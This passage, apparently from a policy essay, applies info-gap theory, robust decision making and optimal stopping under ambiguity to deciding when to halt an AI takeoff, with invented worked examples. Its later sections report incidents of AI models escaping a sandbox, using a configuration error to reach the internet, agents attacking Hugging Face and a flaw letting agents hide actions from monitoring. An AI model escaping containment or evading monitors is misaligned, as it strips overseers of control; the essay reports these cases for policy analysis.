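In the three-option example, the unknown can be p, the probability that the takeoff is dangerous. Suppose the best estimate of p is 2 percent and the expected loss must be at most K. Continuing meets this requirement if p is at most K/100, and waiting meets it if p is at most (K − 4)/31. The robustness of each option is the distance from 2 percent to its upper limit on p. Halting loses 20 at any p, so it meets the requirement at every p if K is at least 20 and at none otherwise.

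| Limit on expected loss | Continue | Prepare and wait | Halt now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 points | 1.2 points | Fails |
| 10 | 8 points | 17.4 points | Fails |
| 20 | 18 points | 49.6 points | Any error |

The errors are in percentage points. With a limit of 10, for instance, waiting is acceptable unless the true probability is more than 17.4 points above the estimate.

When robustness is plotted against the limit, the curves for continuing and waiting cross at 5.8. At the best estimate, continuing has the lower expected loss (2, against 4.62 for waiting), so it can meet stricter limits. But each extra percentage point of danger adds 1 to the loss from continuing and only 0.31 to the loss from waiting, so the robustness of waiting grows faster as the limit loosens. Continuing is therefore the most robust choice below 5.8, and waiting is the most robust from 5.8 up to 20. From 20 on, halting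 meets the limit whatever the probability.

The official who tolerates the largest loss is the one who halts, because halting brings a certain loss of 20, and only someone who can accept that loss can get complete protection against error. The verdict also changes abruptly, since lowering the limit from 20 to 19 leaves halting with no robustness at all, although its loss exceeds the new limit by only 1.

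The result also depends on whether the official limits the expected loss or the chance of catastrophe. Suppose the official sets a ceiling of 1 percent on the chance of catastrophe. Continuing fails at the best estimate, and waiting is acceptable only if p is below 6.7 percent. Halting now always succeeds because the two-state example assumes that an immediate halt works, so it is the most robust option however strict the ceiling is.

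Errors can also turn out well. *Opportuneness* is the smallest error at which an unusually good result becomes possible. *Contaminant remediation decision analysis using information gap theory* (2011) gives its formula alongside that for robustness. For a desired loss W, lower than the estimated one, it is

β̂(c, W) = min {α : loss(c, u) ≤ W for some u in U(α)}

A smaller value is better, because less has to go unexpectedly well. The official may hope for an expected loss of only 1. Continuing could achieve that if the danger were one percentage point below the estimate. Waiting could not achieve it at any probability, because the preparations alone cause a loss of 4. With a limit of 10, waiting is therefore more robust and continuing is more opportune, so the official has to decide which property matters more.

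### From a requirement to a date

In the halt-date model, the unknown is the hazard. Keep the earlier estimate of 1 percent in the first month, rising by one percentage point a month, and suppose that the true hazard could exceed it by the same proportion in every month. The requirement is now a minimum expected gain. Choosing among whole months gives these dates, again from invented numbers:

| Required expected gain | Most robust date for the halt | How far the hazard can exceed the estimate |
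|---|---|---|
| 9 | After 4 months | 9% |
| 6 | After 3 months | 49% |
| 3 | After 2 months | 133% |
| 1 | After 1 month | 300% |
| 0 | Now | Any amount |

Someone who insists on nearly all of the expected benefit halts in the same month as someone who maximises expected value, and has almost no protection if the hazard is higher than they think. Someone who gives up a third of that benefit halts only a month earlier, and their estimate of the hazard can be wrong by almost half.

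Info-gap theory can't be used to choose a date until someone decides how much loss is tolerable or how much gain is necessary. The starting estimate limits what they can require. An official who thinks the hazard is twice as high can expect a gain of at most about 4, whichever month they choose. They have to require less than an official with the lower estimate could, and a lower requirement leads to an earlier halt.

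### New options and familiar ones

Ben-Haim uses the term *innovation dilemma* for a choice between a promising but unfamiliar option and a less attractive but better understood one. *Managing innovation dilemmas* (Ben-Haim, 2019) describes such choices in medicine, energy and weapons, and *Info-Gap Theory* (Ben-Haim, 2025) extends the idea to public policy in general. There appears to be no published info-gap study of AI policy, and the closest guide is a study of how to deal with a moth.

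The light brown apple moth is an Australian pest that was found in Berkeley, California, in 2007. Officials started an eradication programme that included spraying pheromones from aircraft. Several entomologists at the University of California objected that the moth had been in the state for decades, did no damage and could not be eradicated. After public protests, a court suspended the spraying in 2008, and officials later gave up on eradication.

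Ben-Haim, Osteen and Moffitt (2013), in *Policy Dilemma of Innovation*, analysed the choice with numbers typical of the case. Doing nothing has an estimated loss of $1.1 billion, with an estimated error of $0.2 billion. Eradication costs $0.09 billion and reduces the estimated loss to $0.55 billion. But it might fail or do unexpected harm, so its estimated error is $0.55 billion too. Robustness is then the number of these error units by which the estimate can be wrong:

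(largest acceptable loss − total estimated loss) / estimated error

If the largest acceptable loss is $1.2 billion, eradication can withstand an error of about one unit, and doing nothing can withstand half a unit. At $2 billion, eradication can withstand about 2.5 units, and doing nothing can withstand 4.5. The two options can withstand the same error when the largest acceptable loss is about $1.4 billion.

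The more robust option may still not be robust enough to rely on. In the range where eradication is more robust, it can withstand at most about 1.3 units of error. An official who thinks an error of three units is credible can't count on either option to keep the loss that low. Ben-Haim and colleagues conclude that such an official should accept the possibility of a larger loss and do nothing.

The analysis also covers a decision over two periods, in which the official can intervene in both, one or neither. If the acceptable loss is below $2.3 billion, intervening in both periods is the most robust plan, followed by intervening only in the first. If it is above $2.3 billion, the entire ranking of the plans reverses.

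These results depend heavily on the error units. If the estimated error were $0.2 billion for both options, the curves would never cross, and eradication would always be more robust. As a precaution, the first calculations leave out the view that the moth was harmless. The study later assigns probabilities to the views, which the rest of the analysis was meant to avoid, and gives this one 70 percent. Doing nothing is then the most robust plan at every limit.

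Anyone who applied this to a takeoff would have to decide which option is less familiar. Continuing would lead to systems that nobody has built before, but nobody has enforced a worldwide halt on a technology of this kind either. Analysts would tend to find whichever option they assigned the smaller error more robust, so the calculation would expose their disagreement about those errors without resolving it.

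### Sniedovich's objections

The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich has campaigned against info-gap since 2006 and calls it a "voodoo decision theory". He objects that its robustness function is a version of maximin, although its supporters present it as something new. He makes this case in *The Art and Science of Modeling Decision-Making Under Severe Uncertainty* (2007) and *A Classical Decision Theoretic Perspective on Worst-Case Analysis* (2011).

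Info-gap produces the same choice as maximin applied to the following game. The decision maker chooses an option and an error size α together, and nature then picks the most harmful value in U(α). The payoff is α if the requirement still holds and zero if it does not.

The three-option example shows the connection. With a range of 2 to 30 percent for p, the rule for a set of priors selected waiting, which had a worst expected loss of 13.3. An official using info-gap starts from a limit on the loss instead of a range for p. With a limit of 13.3, they also pick waiting, whose expected loss stays within that limit for p up to 30 percent.

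Ben-Haim and colleagues reply that the methods differ in practice because a worst-case rule requires knowing the worst case. Someone who cannot describe even typical cases well is unlikely to know the worst one, but may still know what result they could accept. A passage quoted in Sniedovich's *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2010) shows that some info-gap researchers acknowledge a formal relation to worst-case rules.

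Sniedovich seems right about the mathematics, and Ben-Haim about what each method requires of its user. But people deciding on a halt may not find it easier to agree on a tolerable loss than on a range of probabilities, because those who value AI's benefits differently will also disagree about how much of them society can tolerate losing.

Sniedovich's other objection is more serious. Info-gap is meant for *severe* uncertainty, in which the best estimate may be little better than a guess, yet its calculation starts from that estimate and works outwards until the choice fails. In *A bird's view of info-gap decision theory*, he argues that this is the same as a much older measure, the *radius of stability*, and is inherently local. It gives the size of the safe region around the estimate but no information about what lies beyond that region, where the true value may well be if the estimate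 is poor.

Ben-Haim could reply that the sets have no upper bound, so the analysis places no limit on how wrong the estimate can be. He would be right about the sets, but the calculation for each option stops at the first failure.

The ecologist Mark Burgman offered a different defence, that a manager eventually has to commit to a plan and it is then useful to know how wrong the estimate can be before the plan fails. Sniedovich replies in *Info-gap decision theory and the small applied world of environmental decision-making* that ecologists had been using the theory to find robust decisions under severe uncertainty, and that he knew of no study in the field that used it only to check a decision already made. Burgman's defence is reasonable for that narrower use. A government that had already decided to wait could use info-gap to find out how bad the danger would have to be before waiting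 became unacceptable.

Keith Hayes, of the Australian national science agency CSIRO, and three colleagues assessed the theory in *Severe uncertainty and info-gap decision theory* (2013). According to extracts that Sniedovich, a party to the dispute, selected for his page, their four concerns were sensitivity to the initial estimate, the local nature of the analysis, arbitrary choices in describing the errors, and judgements of plausibility with no basis in the theory. They advised ecologists not to adopt the method by default, and asked future users to explain why it should give insight in their case.

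An earlier report by Hayes was somewhat kinder to the method. In passages that Sniedovich reproduces in *The CSIRO Report (Keith Hayes, 2011)*, Hayes says the method's greatest strength is that it puts uncertainty at the forefront of a decision. He adds that if robustness is low where two curves cross, the evidence is too weak for a reliable choice. In the three-option example, the curves for continuing and waiting cross at an error of 3.8 percentage points, which is a very small margin when credible estimates run from 2 to 60 percent. An official who continues because of a limit below 5.8 is therefore relying on an estimate that the evidence cannot support.

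### When the danger is far from the estimate

The objection about locality is weaker when there is only one unknown and higher values of it are always worse. With a limit of 10, continuing is acceptable for any p up to 10 percent and waiting for any p up to 19.4 percent, so waiting is acceptable whenever continuing is. If the best estimate were 8 percent instead of 2, both margins would shrink by six points and the margin for waiting would still be larger. Ben-Haim claims that a more robust option is often more likely to meet the requirement. Here, waiting is at least as likely as continuing to meet it, whatever the odds of different values of p.

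This no longer holds if the failure rate of late halts is unknown too. Suppose its best estimate is 15 percent, the limit on loss is 15, and both the failure rate and p could exceed their estimates by the same proportion. If the estimate for p is 2 percent, continuing is acceptable until p is 7.5 times its estimate, while waiting is acceptable until both quantities are about 5.5 times theirs, so continuing is more robust. If the estimate for p is 10 percent, the multiples are 1.5 for continuing and 2.2 for waiting, so waiting is more robust. Two officials with the same tolerance for loss can therefore reach opposite conclusions because they started with different estimates of p.

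Even officials who share an estimate can disagree if they measure errors differently. If both quantities exceed their estimates by the same number of percentage points instead of the same proportion, then with the earlier estimate of 2 percent, waiting can withstand an error of almost 20 points and continuing only 13. The choice changes from continuing to waiting, although only the measure of error is different. How to measure error is the kind of arbitrary choice that worried Hayes and his colleagues, and an official who wants a particular result could exploit it.

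Robustness also doesn't measure how badly an option fails once it breaks the limit. When only p is unknown and the limit is 5.8, continuing and waiting are equally robust, but if the danger is 60 percent likely, continuing has an expected loss of 60 and waiting one of 22.6. People who fear a takeoff care most about that difference. To cover the case they fear, the official could look for the option that stays acceptable up to 60 percent under the strictest possible limit. That option is halting, with a limit of 20. But the official has then chosen a range of probabilities and compared the worst expected losses within it, which is the rule for a set of priors.

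An estimate from the debate over takeoff shows how hard it can be to interpret a margin. Cunningham and colleagues estimated a productivity gain of 9 percent per index point, which would have to be about two-thirds higher to reach their threshold for self-sustaining acceleration. That margin would be comfortable if researchers had measured the gain many times, but there is little direct evidence for it. An official would have to decide whether an error of two-thirds is plausible, which is the kind of judgement about likelihood that info-gap was supposed to avoid.

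## Robust decision making and plans with triggers

Info-gap analysis works outwards from one best estimate, so it can miss a danger far from that estimate. *Robust decision making* (RDM) instead tests each plan against many possible futures, spread over the whole range that the evidence allows. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American policy institute, developed the method around 2000. According to *Robust Decision Making (RDM)* (Lempert, 2019), it aims to use computers to make better decisions rather than better predictions.

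Expected-value analysis can't rank the options until people agree on the odds. Analysts who use robust decision making (RDM) start instead with proposed plans and look for the conditions under which each one fails. Officials may then agree on a change that protects a plan against those conditions, even if they never agree on how likely the conditions are.

### Finding where a plan fails

*Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad 2020) illustrates the method with an early study of climate policy by Robalino and Lempert, who asked whether governments should subsidise clean technologies as well as tax carbon. To frame the decision, they listed the policies (a tax, a subsidy or both), the results that mattered and the quantities they were unsure about. They connected these in a model of an economy in which many different agents decide how to use energy.

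The uncertain quantities could combine in far more ways than a computer could test, so a search algorithm picked 1,611 combinations that were as varied as possible but still reproduced economic history from 1950 to 2000. Projected emissions for the middle of this century differed by up to a factor of ten across these combinations. Robalino and Lempert then varied the five quantities that mattered most and computed each policy's regret in each simulated future.

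Analysts now usually follow this with *scenario discovery*, in which a statistical algorithm looks for a few simple conditions that separate the futures where a plan fails from those where it succeeds. One such algorithm, the patient rule induction method, starts with all the futures and repeatedly trims a thin slice off the range of one quantity, so that failures make up a growing share of the futures that remain. The analyst wants a short description that covers most of the failures. In the climate study, adding a subsidy could improve on the tax alone if people's preferences differed and either clean technologies became much cheaper with use or their users learned a lot from them.

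In the last step, analysts revise the plan and test it again. The simulations cover only a sample of what could happen, so the analysts also search the full range of possibilities for counterexamples to their planned recommendation.

### A lake with an unknown threshold

Lempert and Collins (2007), in *Managing the Risk of Uncertain Threshold Responses*, studied a problem that resembles the timing of a halt. A town on a clear lake wants economic development, which brings pollution. The lake will suddenly turn cloudy, possibly for good, if its phosphorus concentration rises above some unknown level. The town has to decide how much pollution to allow.

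In the model, the concentration changes from year to year as follows:

next concentration = B × present concentration + natural inflow + town's pollution (+ r, once the lake is past the threshold)

ENGS 199.20's *Lab 4* (2025), a university exercise that rebuilds the model, sets B at 0.2, the average natural inflow at 0.1 and r at 0.25. The town gains 1 for each unit of pollution it allows and loses 10 for each year the lake is cloudy. With these numbers, a cloudy lake settles at a concentration of about 0.44 even if the town stops polluting. If the threshold is lower than that, a lake that crosses it will not normally recover.

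The town can only learn where the threshold is by approaching it, because its measurements are very noisy until the concentration is close. The town follows a rule with three settings: how much pollution to allow at first, how fast to let it grow, and how large a safety margin to keep below the estimated threshold.

Suppose evidence from nearby lakes puts the threshold between 0.3 and 0.9, most likely around 0.8. The strategy with the highest expected utility then allows 0.31 units of pollution at the start. If the threshold is 0.9, pollution rises and levels off safely. If it is 0.3, the first year's pollution tips the lake, and the town cuts back only afterwards.

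The exercise compares this strategy with a cautious one that starts at 0.01. The optimal strategy has a regret of about 293 if the threshold is 0.3, and the cautious strategy has a regret of about 8 if it is 0.9. Between these two cases, the town should use the optimal strategy only if it would give odds of about 37 to 1 that the neighbouring lakes are a good guide. The exercise does not fully reproduce the original results, and its cautious strategy was guessed from a chart, so the figures only roughly illustrate how much worse one mistake can be than the other.

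Lempert and Collins compared maximising expected utility, a precautionary principle and three kinds of robust choice. A robust strategy might give up a little expected performance to depend less on its assumptions, do well enough in a wide range of futures, or keep options open. These three criteria led to similar strategies. Lempert and Collins found that a robust strategy may be preferable to the optimal one when the uncertainty is deep enough and there are enough alternatives. They conclude that robust methods capture the spirit of the precautionary principle while addressing some of its shortcomings. If the only alternatives were a permanent halt and full speed, analysts using these methods could do little more than describe how each fails.

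A later study of the lake, *Many-objective robust decision making for managing an ecosystem*, also found that the strategy with the highest expected utility did much worse under deep uncertainty. Greater uncertainty can also make people who maximise expected utility less careful. *Skill (or lack thereof) of data-model fusion techniques* reports earlier research in which a decision maker cut pollution as the threshold became harder to locate, but went back to polluting heavily once the threshold was so uncertain that cutting back might make no difference. An official who thought the point of no return could be almost anywhere, including in the past, might similarly see little use in halting AI acceleration.

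The town controls how fast the lake approaches the threshold, so it can stop to take measurements when the signs become clearer. But in a takeoff, progress speeds itself up, and developers might pass through the period of clear evidence before anyone had time to interpret it.

### Testing the three options

A small version of the method works on the three-option example. Suppose the chance that a late halt fails ranges from 0 to 50 percent, and the loss from a halt ranges from 5 to 60. Either the takeoff is dangerous or the alarm is false, and a plan fails if its regret is above 20. These numbers are again invented.

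Continuing fails in every dangerous takeoff, because it loses at least 40 more than an immediate halt. Waiting fails only if the takeoff is dangerous and late halts fail more than 20 percent of the time. Halting fails only if the alarm is false and a halt costs more than 20. The plans that pass in both states are:

| | Halt costs 20 or less | Halt costs more than 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Late halts fail at most 20% of the time | Halt now; prepare and wait | Prepare and wait |
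| Late halts fail more than 20% of the time | Halt now | None |

This map shows that officials need to know only which side of 20 each quantity is on, not its precise value. One answer may be enough. Waiting is acceptable if officials can show that late halts are reliable, however much a halt costs, and halting is acceptable if they can show that it costs little, even if late halts are unreliable. An enforcement exercise or a careful estimate of the halt's cost might therefore be more useful than another survey on the probability of catastrophe.

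That probability does not appear on the map. It matters again if halts are both expensive and unreliable, because then every plan fails in at least one state. The officials have to decide which failure they would rather risk, or find a better plan.

Better preparation is one possible improvement. Suppose spending another 5 on it, in either state, halves the chance that a late halt fails. If that chance was f before, the regret of waiting in a dangerous takeoff becomes 5 + 50f, and waiting passes if f is at most 30 percent.

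A halt that is easier to lift does even better. If lifting the halt early always cut the loss from a false alarm by 70 percent, as in the earlier drop from 20 to 6, a loss of 60 would fall to 18, so halting would pass everywhere on the map.

A search for counterexamples reveals a problem with this apparent solution. In the state with the reckless rival, halting and waiting both have a regret above 20, so both fail. The officials would then also need to know whether inspectors could detect a rival in time. Waiting would fail more easily if the catastrophe were worse than the test assumed.

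There appears to be no published RDM study of an AI halt. In *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, Lempert (2025) makes a general case for such methods in times of rapid change. A closer precedent is *Reopening California*, which tested plans for relaxing COVID-19 restrictions across many futures and several outcomes. It judged each plan by the 75th percentile of its regret, the level exceeded in only a quarter of futures. Plans that kept the same level of caution throughout were dominated.

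A study of an AI halt would be harder to do well. Robalino and Lempert could discard futures that did not fit fifty years of economic history, but there is no past AI takeoff to check futures against. The range of futures would therefore depend largely on what the modellers considered plausible, and critics could dispute any plan's success by adding a future in which it failed.

### Doing well enough in most futures

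RDM analysts often show officials the main trade-offs and leave the choice to them. When they recommend a rule, it is usually *robust satisficing*, which means choosing the plan that does well enough across the widest range of futures. Analysts can also apply this rule to a set of priors, choosing the plan whose expected result is good enough under as many of the priors as possible.

The philosophers Mogensen and Thorstad base the case for robust decision making on the weaknesses of other rules. A plan that is optimal on one's best guess may be disastrous on other estimates that the evidence does not rule out. Several rules for sets of priors have a related weakness. Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule, for example, judges each plan by the prior that gives it the lowest expected utility and ignores the more moderate priors.

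With estimates of danger from 2 to 60 percent, that rule selected halting. Suppose the officials instead consider a plan good enough if its expected loss is at most 15. Waiting then meets the limit for estimates up to about 35 percent, and continuing meets it for estimates up to 15 percent. Halting never meets it, so robust satisficing selects waiting. If they raise the limit to 20, halting meets it for every estimate and is selected instead. Mogensen and Thorstad know of no guidance from RDM's developers on where to set such a limit.

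A more basic problem is how to count futures. Saying that one plan succeeds in more futures than another requires some way to measure how many there are, and treating them all equally looks very much like giving them equal probabilities. On the map above, waiting passes in 40 percent of the area and halting in 27 percent. If the officials had allowed for failure rates up to 100 percent instead of 50, without any new evidence about AI, waiting would pass in only 20 percent of the area and halting would pass in more of it than waiting.

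The rule derives from Starr's *domain criterion*, which explicitly gives equal weight to every possible assignment of probabilities. Savage had already objected to putting probabilities on probabilities, because they average out to a single probability for each state. RDM was supposed to avoid relying on such single probabilities.

Mogensen and Thorstad offer a possible reply, though they are not sure how convincing it is. If the evidence is too thin to support any single probability, no prior in the set is the correct one, so a measure of how many priors favour a plan is not a probability that the plan is right. RDM's developers often write as if the true probabilities existed but were unknown, which would undermine the reply. It also fails if the officials count futures instead of priors, since exactly one future will happen.

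It is also unclear why officials should settle for a plan that is good enough. Herbert Simon, whose work on satisficing RDM's developers cite, was describing a search in which stopping at the first acceptable option saves effort. That reason no longer applies once all the plans are known. A loose version of the rule could also permit a dominated plan, such as a climate policy that is acceptable in enough futures but worse than another policy in every future. Mogensen and Thorstad think this makes it urgent to state the rule precisely.

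Discarding dominated plans first would help but would not solve the whole problem. If late halts fail 1 percent of the time and a halt causes a loss of 19, halting and waiting both pass the test above. But the largest regret is 19 for halting and only 4 for waiting, which seems a good reason to wait.

We cannot yet judge from experience how well these methods work, because they are new and many of the decisions they are meant for take decades to show results. Robust satisficing is probably most useful for eliminating fragile plans. Choosing between two plans that remain requires comparing how well they perform.

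### Plans that adapt

Preparing and waiting can succeed only if somebody notices when the waiting has to end. RAND planners had already developed a method for this, *assumption-based planning*, originally for the US Army. They identify a plan's *load-bearing* assumptions, those that would make the plan fail if they proved false. The main assumption behind waiting is that a late halt will work. Planners can try to keep it true, for instance by training inspectors, and prepare a fallback in case it fails. They also choose *signposts*, developments to watch for early signs that an assumption is failing.

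In 2013 the Dutch water researcher Marjolijn Haasnoot and her colleagues introduced *dynamic adaptive policy pathways*, a planning method with more emphasis on timing. Planners draw the possible sequences of actions like a metro map. Every action eventually stops being good enough, as when the sea rises too high for a dike, and the planners must switch to another action before then. They choose a *trigger* in advance, an observable reading at which they will start the next action. If raising the dike takes ten years, the trigger has to come at least ten years before the water gets too high.

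The time needed to organise a halt matters in the same way. In the halt-date model with a rising hazard, the best choice was to halt after four months, for an expected value of about 9.9. If organising a halt takes nine months, it would come five months late even if the authority gave the order today, with an expected value of about 2.4 and a total risk of catastrophe of about 37 percent. Preparing in advance would therefore be worth about 7.5 in this model, before subtracting its cost, which is a reason to build the capacity to halt before deciding whether to use it.

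That capacity would include legal powers, a register of large data centres, and people who know how to shut them down. It could also include changes to hardware. Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* describes an October 2026 proposal by more than two dozen researchers for a pause of about ten years. Under the proposal, manufacturers would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make *inference-only* chips, which can efficiently run existing models but not train new ones.

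The researchers propose this as a way to carry out a pause, but a government could also pay to develop and test the chips now and decide later whether to require them. A hardware pause would be hard to evade, which should reduce the chance that a halt fails. But it would be slow to undo because factories would have to switch back, so a false alarm would do more harm. Chips that can train models are already in data centres, so the authority would need to control those as well.

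### Conditional pauses

Under a *conditional pause*, developers must stop making a model more capable once standard tests show that it has reached a set level of danger. They may go on only after showing that they have dealt with the risk. This is easier to agree on than an immediate halt because it lets current work continue. Many people who oppose a general halt would accept that nobody should build a system known to be very dangerous. Pausing later also gives safety researchers more capable models to study, an advantage that Bostrom points out.

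But a conditional rule is more complicated than a ban, and developers may find ways around the tests. The tests can also miss the danger. A lower threshold reduces that risk but causes more false alarms, and the right balance depends on how noisy the test results are.

Some leading companies now support versions of this idea. In June, Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* that Anthropic wants laboratories to prepare for a coordinated slowdown if models begin to build their own successors. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* describes a checkpoint system that Amodei suggested, in which a model that reaches a defined capability threshold could not advance or be deployed without evidence of specific safety properties. In an essay of 30 November, OpenAI's leaders proposed limiting how far AI may exceed human intelligence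 and requiring safeguards before each successive threshold.

"Models begin to build their own successors" needs a measure and a threshold before it can serve as a trigger. Anthropic's own scale offers one possible measure, the share of research done with no human in the loop, which was zero in September. METR's estimate of acceleration is another, but it depends heavily on the method. If the agreed trigger had been a doubling of the pace of progress, METR's main estimate would have fallen just short, but some other ways of analysing the benchmarks would have reached it. An agreement would therefore have to specify the data, the calculation and who carries it out, as well as the threshold.

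### Whether anyone acts on the trigger

Even a clear trigger is useless if the authority ignores it. In the original three-option example, waiting has a regret of 15 in a dangerous takeoff. If the authority ignores the trigger and never halts, the loss is 104 (the catastrophe plus the preparations) and the regret is 84. The expected regret from waiting therefore exceeds the limit of 20 if the chance that the authority will ignore the trigger is above about 7 percent. Few governments or companies could credibly promise to keep the chance below that.

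The companies' record on their own pledges is not encouraging. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the revised policy, it would not pause without a significant lead over its competitors. The trigger now depends on competition as well as safety, and competition may be fiercest during a takeoff.

Companies paused in mid-2026, mostly in response to security incidents. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported in August that OpenAI had paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, a sealed-off test environment. Anthropic's pause that summer also followed security incidents.

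OpenAI gave a slightly broader explanation in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. It cited its agents' attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and preliminary evidence that its forthcoming model Astra might reach the "Critical" level for cyber capability in its safety policy. A threshold fixed in advance therefore played a part, but it was a threshold for hacking ability. Neither company paused because it had measured how fast AI was accelerating research.

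In September OpenAI paused again, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. Teams of AI agents then tried to break out of the company's research environments and found several ways out, which OpenAI fixed. The company itself decided when its safeguards were good enough. It resumed training on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

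Outsiders have had limited means of checking such decisions. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review earlier that year. One weakness could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the fixes.

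These episodes show that a company can stop training quickly if it wants to, but they are weaker evidence that anyone would stop for a takeoff. A break-in is a definite event with an obvious remedy, and OpenAI could resume once it had repaired the faults. Rapid research progress may cause no visible harm, and the company making that progress has the most to lose by stopping.

The four biggest AI laboratories changed their stated position in September, endorsing a slower pace of development within nine hours, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. A few days later, Martin cautioned in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that the laboratories' competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely. The governments of the United States and China have so far refused to impose one, according to Nautilus.

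Anthropic went somewhat further on 30 November, when it postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports. The delay is meant to improve security and alignment (making the model behave as its developers intend), and Amodei said that no security incident had prompted it. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable.

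Of these measures, the waiting period comes closest to a trigger for responding to a takeoff. It applies automatically when a new model is ready, and it targets the loop in which AI improves AI. But it is experimental, Anthropic can abandon it, and it ends after 14 days whatever the company finds. METR's team needed eleven weeks to assess research acceleration at Anthropic, so a comparable assessment would not fit into the waiting period.

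A trigger would be more reliable if it were outside the control of the company that would lose from a pause. OpenAI says its September pause hurt its competitive position, and it has called for common standards so that companies that take longer over safety do not fall behind. A law could apply the same trigger to every developer and have an independent body take the measurements. The law could also make the halt start automatically unless an authority votes to continue, so that deadlock or hesitation would stop development.

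## Waiting for evidence when the odds are unknown

An authority that has prepared for a halt must decide, each time new evidence arrives, whether to keep waiting. Two branches of mathematics deal with this problem. *Optimal stopping* concerns when to end a process whose future is uncertain, and *change detection* concerns how soon noisy measurements can show that something has changed. Both have versions for when the odds are unknown.

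### Stopping with a set of priors

Someone who knows the probabilities can solve a stopping problem by working backwards from the last possible date, when there is nothing left to wait for. On the date before, they compare the payoff from stopping with the expected payoff from continuing, and the larger of the two becomes the value of having reached that date. They then repeat the comparison for each earlier date, back to the present.

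Riedel (2007), in *Optimal Stopping under Ambiguity*, extended this method to people with a set of priors, in a theory that he published in 2009 as *Optimal Stopping With Multiple Priors*. *Ambiguity* is the economists' word for not knowing the probabilities, and a larger set of priors means more of it. As in Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule, the decision maker judges going on by its lowest expected payoff over the set. If X(t) is the payoff from stopping at date t, and T is the last date, the value of the problem at each date is

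U(T) = X(T)

U(t) = max {X(t), min E[U(t+1)]}, with the minimum taken over all priors in the set

Each expectation uses what the decision maker knows at date t. The decision maker should stop on the first date when U(t) equals X(t), which means the worst expected value of going on is no higher than the value of stopping.

Suppose an official in the three-option example can say only that the probability of a dangerous takeoff lies between 20 and 70 percent. Waiting has an expected loss of up to 25.7, compared with 20 from halting, so an official following the rule halts. An official who used the midpoint of 45 percent would wait, with an expected loss of about 18.

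In that example, waiting lasts until the danger is plain, but evidence may arrive sooner. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an assessment is due in a month and has a 30 to 70 percent chance of being reassuring. The official would put the danger at 5 to 35 percent after a reassuring assessment and at 55 to 85 percent after an alarming one. Together, these ranges give the same 20 to 70 percent today.

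Working backwards, the official would go on waiting after a reassuring assessment, with an expected loss of at most 14.9. After an alarming one they would halt, and lose 20 plus whatever the month's delay had added. If the delay adds 2, the worst expected loss from waiting for the assessment is

0.3 × 14.9 + 0.7 × 22 = 19.9

This is just below the loss of 20 from halting now, so the official waits for the assessment. The same rule therefore supports a short wait for useful evidence, though it ruled out open-ended waiting.

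The margin is thin, however, and the official should halt at once if the delay adds more than about 2.2 to the loss. That corresponds to a 2.2 percent chance that the point of no return passed during the month's delay, given an alarming assessment. An official who used the midpoint of every range would accept an added loss of up to 9.8.

Riedel also proved that, for a suitable set of priors, a person following this rule acts like someone who maximises expected value with the worst prior in the set. In his example, a driver looking for a parking space near a pier cannot see whether the spaces ahead are free. If as few as one space in a hundred might be free, the driver should start looking 68 places before the pier and take the first free space. A driver who was sure that one in fifty was free would start only 34 places away. The worst prior depends on the payoffs, so the same person can seem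 pessimistic about one thing in one decision and about its opposite in another.

### When unclear odds hasten a halt and when they delay it

If the payoff from stopping is known, a larger set of priors can make stopping earlier but never later. Alvarez and Christensen (2019) prove this in *A Class of Solvable Multidimensional Stopping Problems*. Adding priors can lower but not raise the worst expected value of continuing, and it leaves the payoff from stopping unchanged. If waiting is worthwhile with the larger set, it is therefore also worthwhile with the smaller one, but the reverse need not hold.

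Not knowing when a disaster will strike can also be a reason to stop earlier. Christensen (2018), in *Optimal decision under ambiguity for diffusion processes*, considers an investor with an option to buy an asset whose price may crash at an unknown time. Before the crash, an investor who plans for the worst possible date should use the option at a lower asset price than they would after it. Someone who fears an unknown point of no return has a similar reason to settle for fewer of AI's benefits.

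Miao and Wang (2004; journal version 2011), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Option Exercise*, show how unknown odds affect the value of waiting. An investor can pay 145 on any one of three dates for a project now worth 100, whose value rises or falls by half each period. The investor discounts a payoff one period later to a fifth of its value. At even odds, they should wait until the last date and invest only if the value has risen twice. If the chance of a rise might be as low as one in four, they should invest after the first rise, because investing then brings a gain of 5, while waiting for another rise would be worth only 4 in the worst case.

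The effect reverses when the result of stopping is unclear. Miao and Wang's closest parallel to a halt is a firm that can leave its industry for an outside opportunity. The firm should leave earlier the less it knows about its future profits, but later the less it knows about the value of the outside opportunity. If it is unsure about both, either effect may be larger. If it knows nothing about its future profits, waiting to see how they turn out has no value, and the firm only needs to compare leaving with staying at the worst possible profits.

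Building a factory is another example, since the owner still faces the uncertainty after acting. *Irreversible Investment and Knightian Uncertainty* (Nishimura and Ozaki 2002; journal version 2007) studies a firm that owns a patent and must build a factory to use it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the factory costs 100 and earns 30 this year, then 150 next year in a boom or 50 in a slump. A firm that waits will build only in a boom. At a 50 percent chance of a boom, and ignoring interest, building now is worth 30 and waiting is worth 25. If the chance might be as low as 30 percent, building now is worth 10 at worst and waiting is worth 15 at worst, so the firm should wait.

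Both values fall, but the value of building now falls more because a firm that has built cannot avoid the slump. Nishimura and Ozaki contrast this with ordinary risk, where the odds are known. More extreme outcomes then also give the firm more reason to wait, but they raise the value of the unused patent, whereas ambiguity lowers it.

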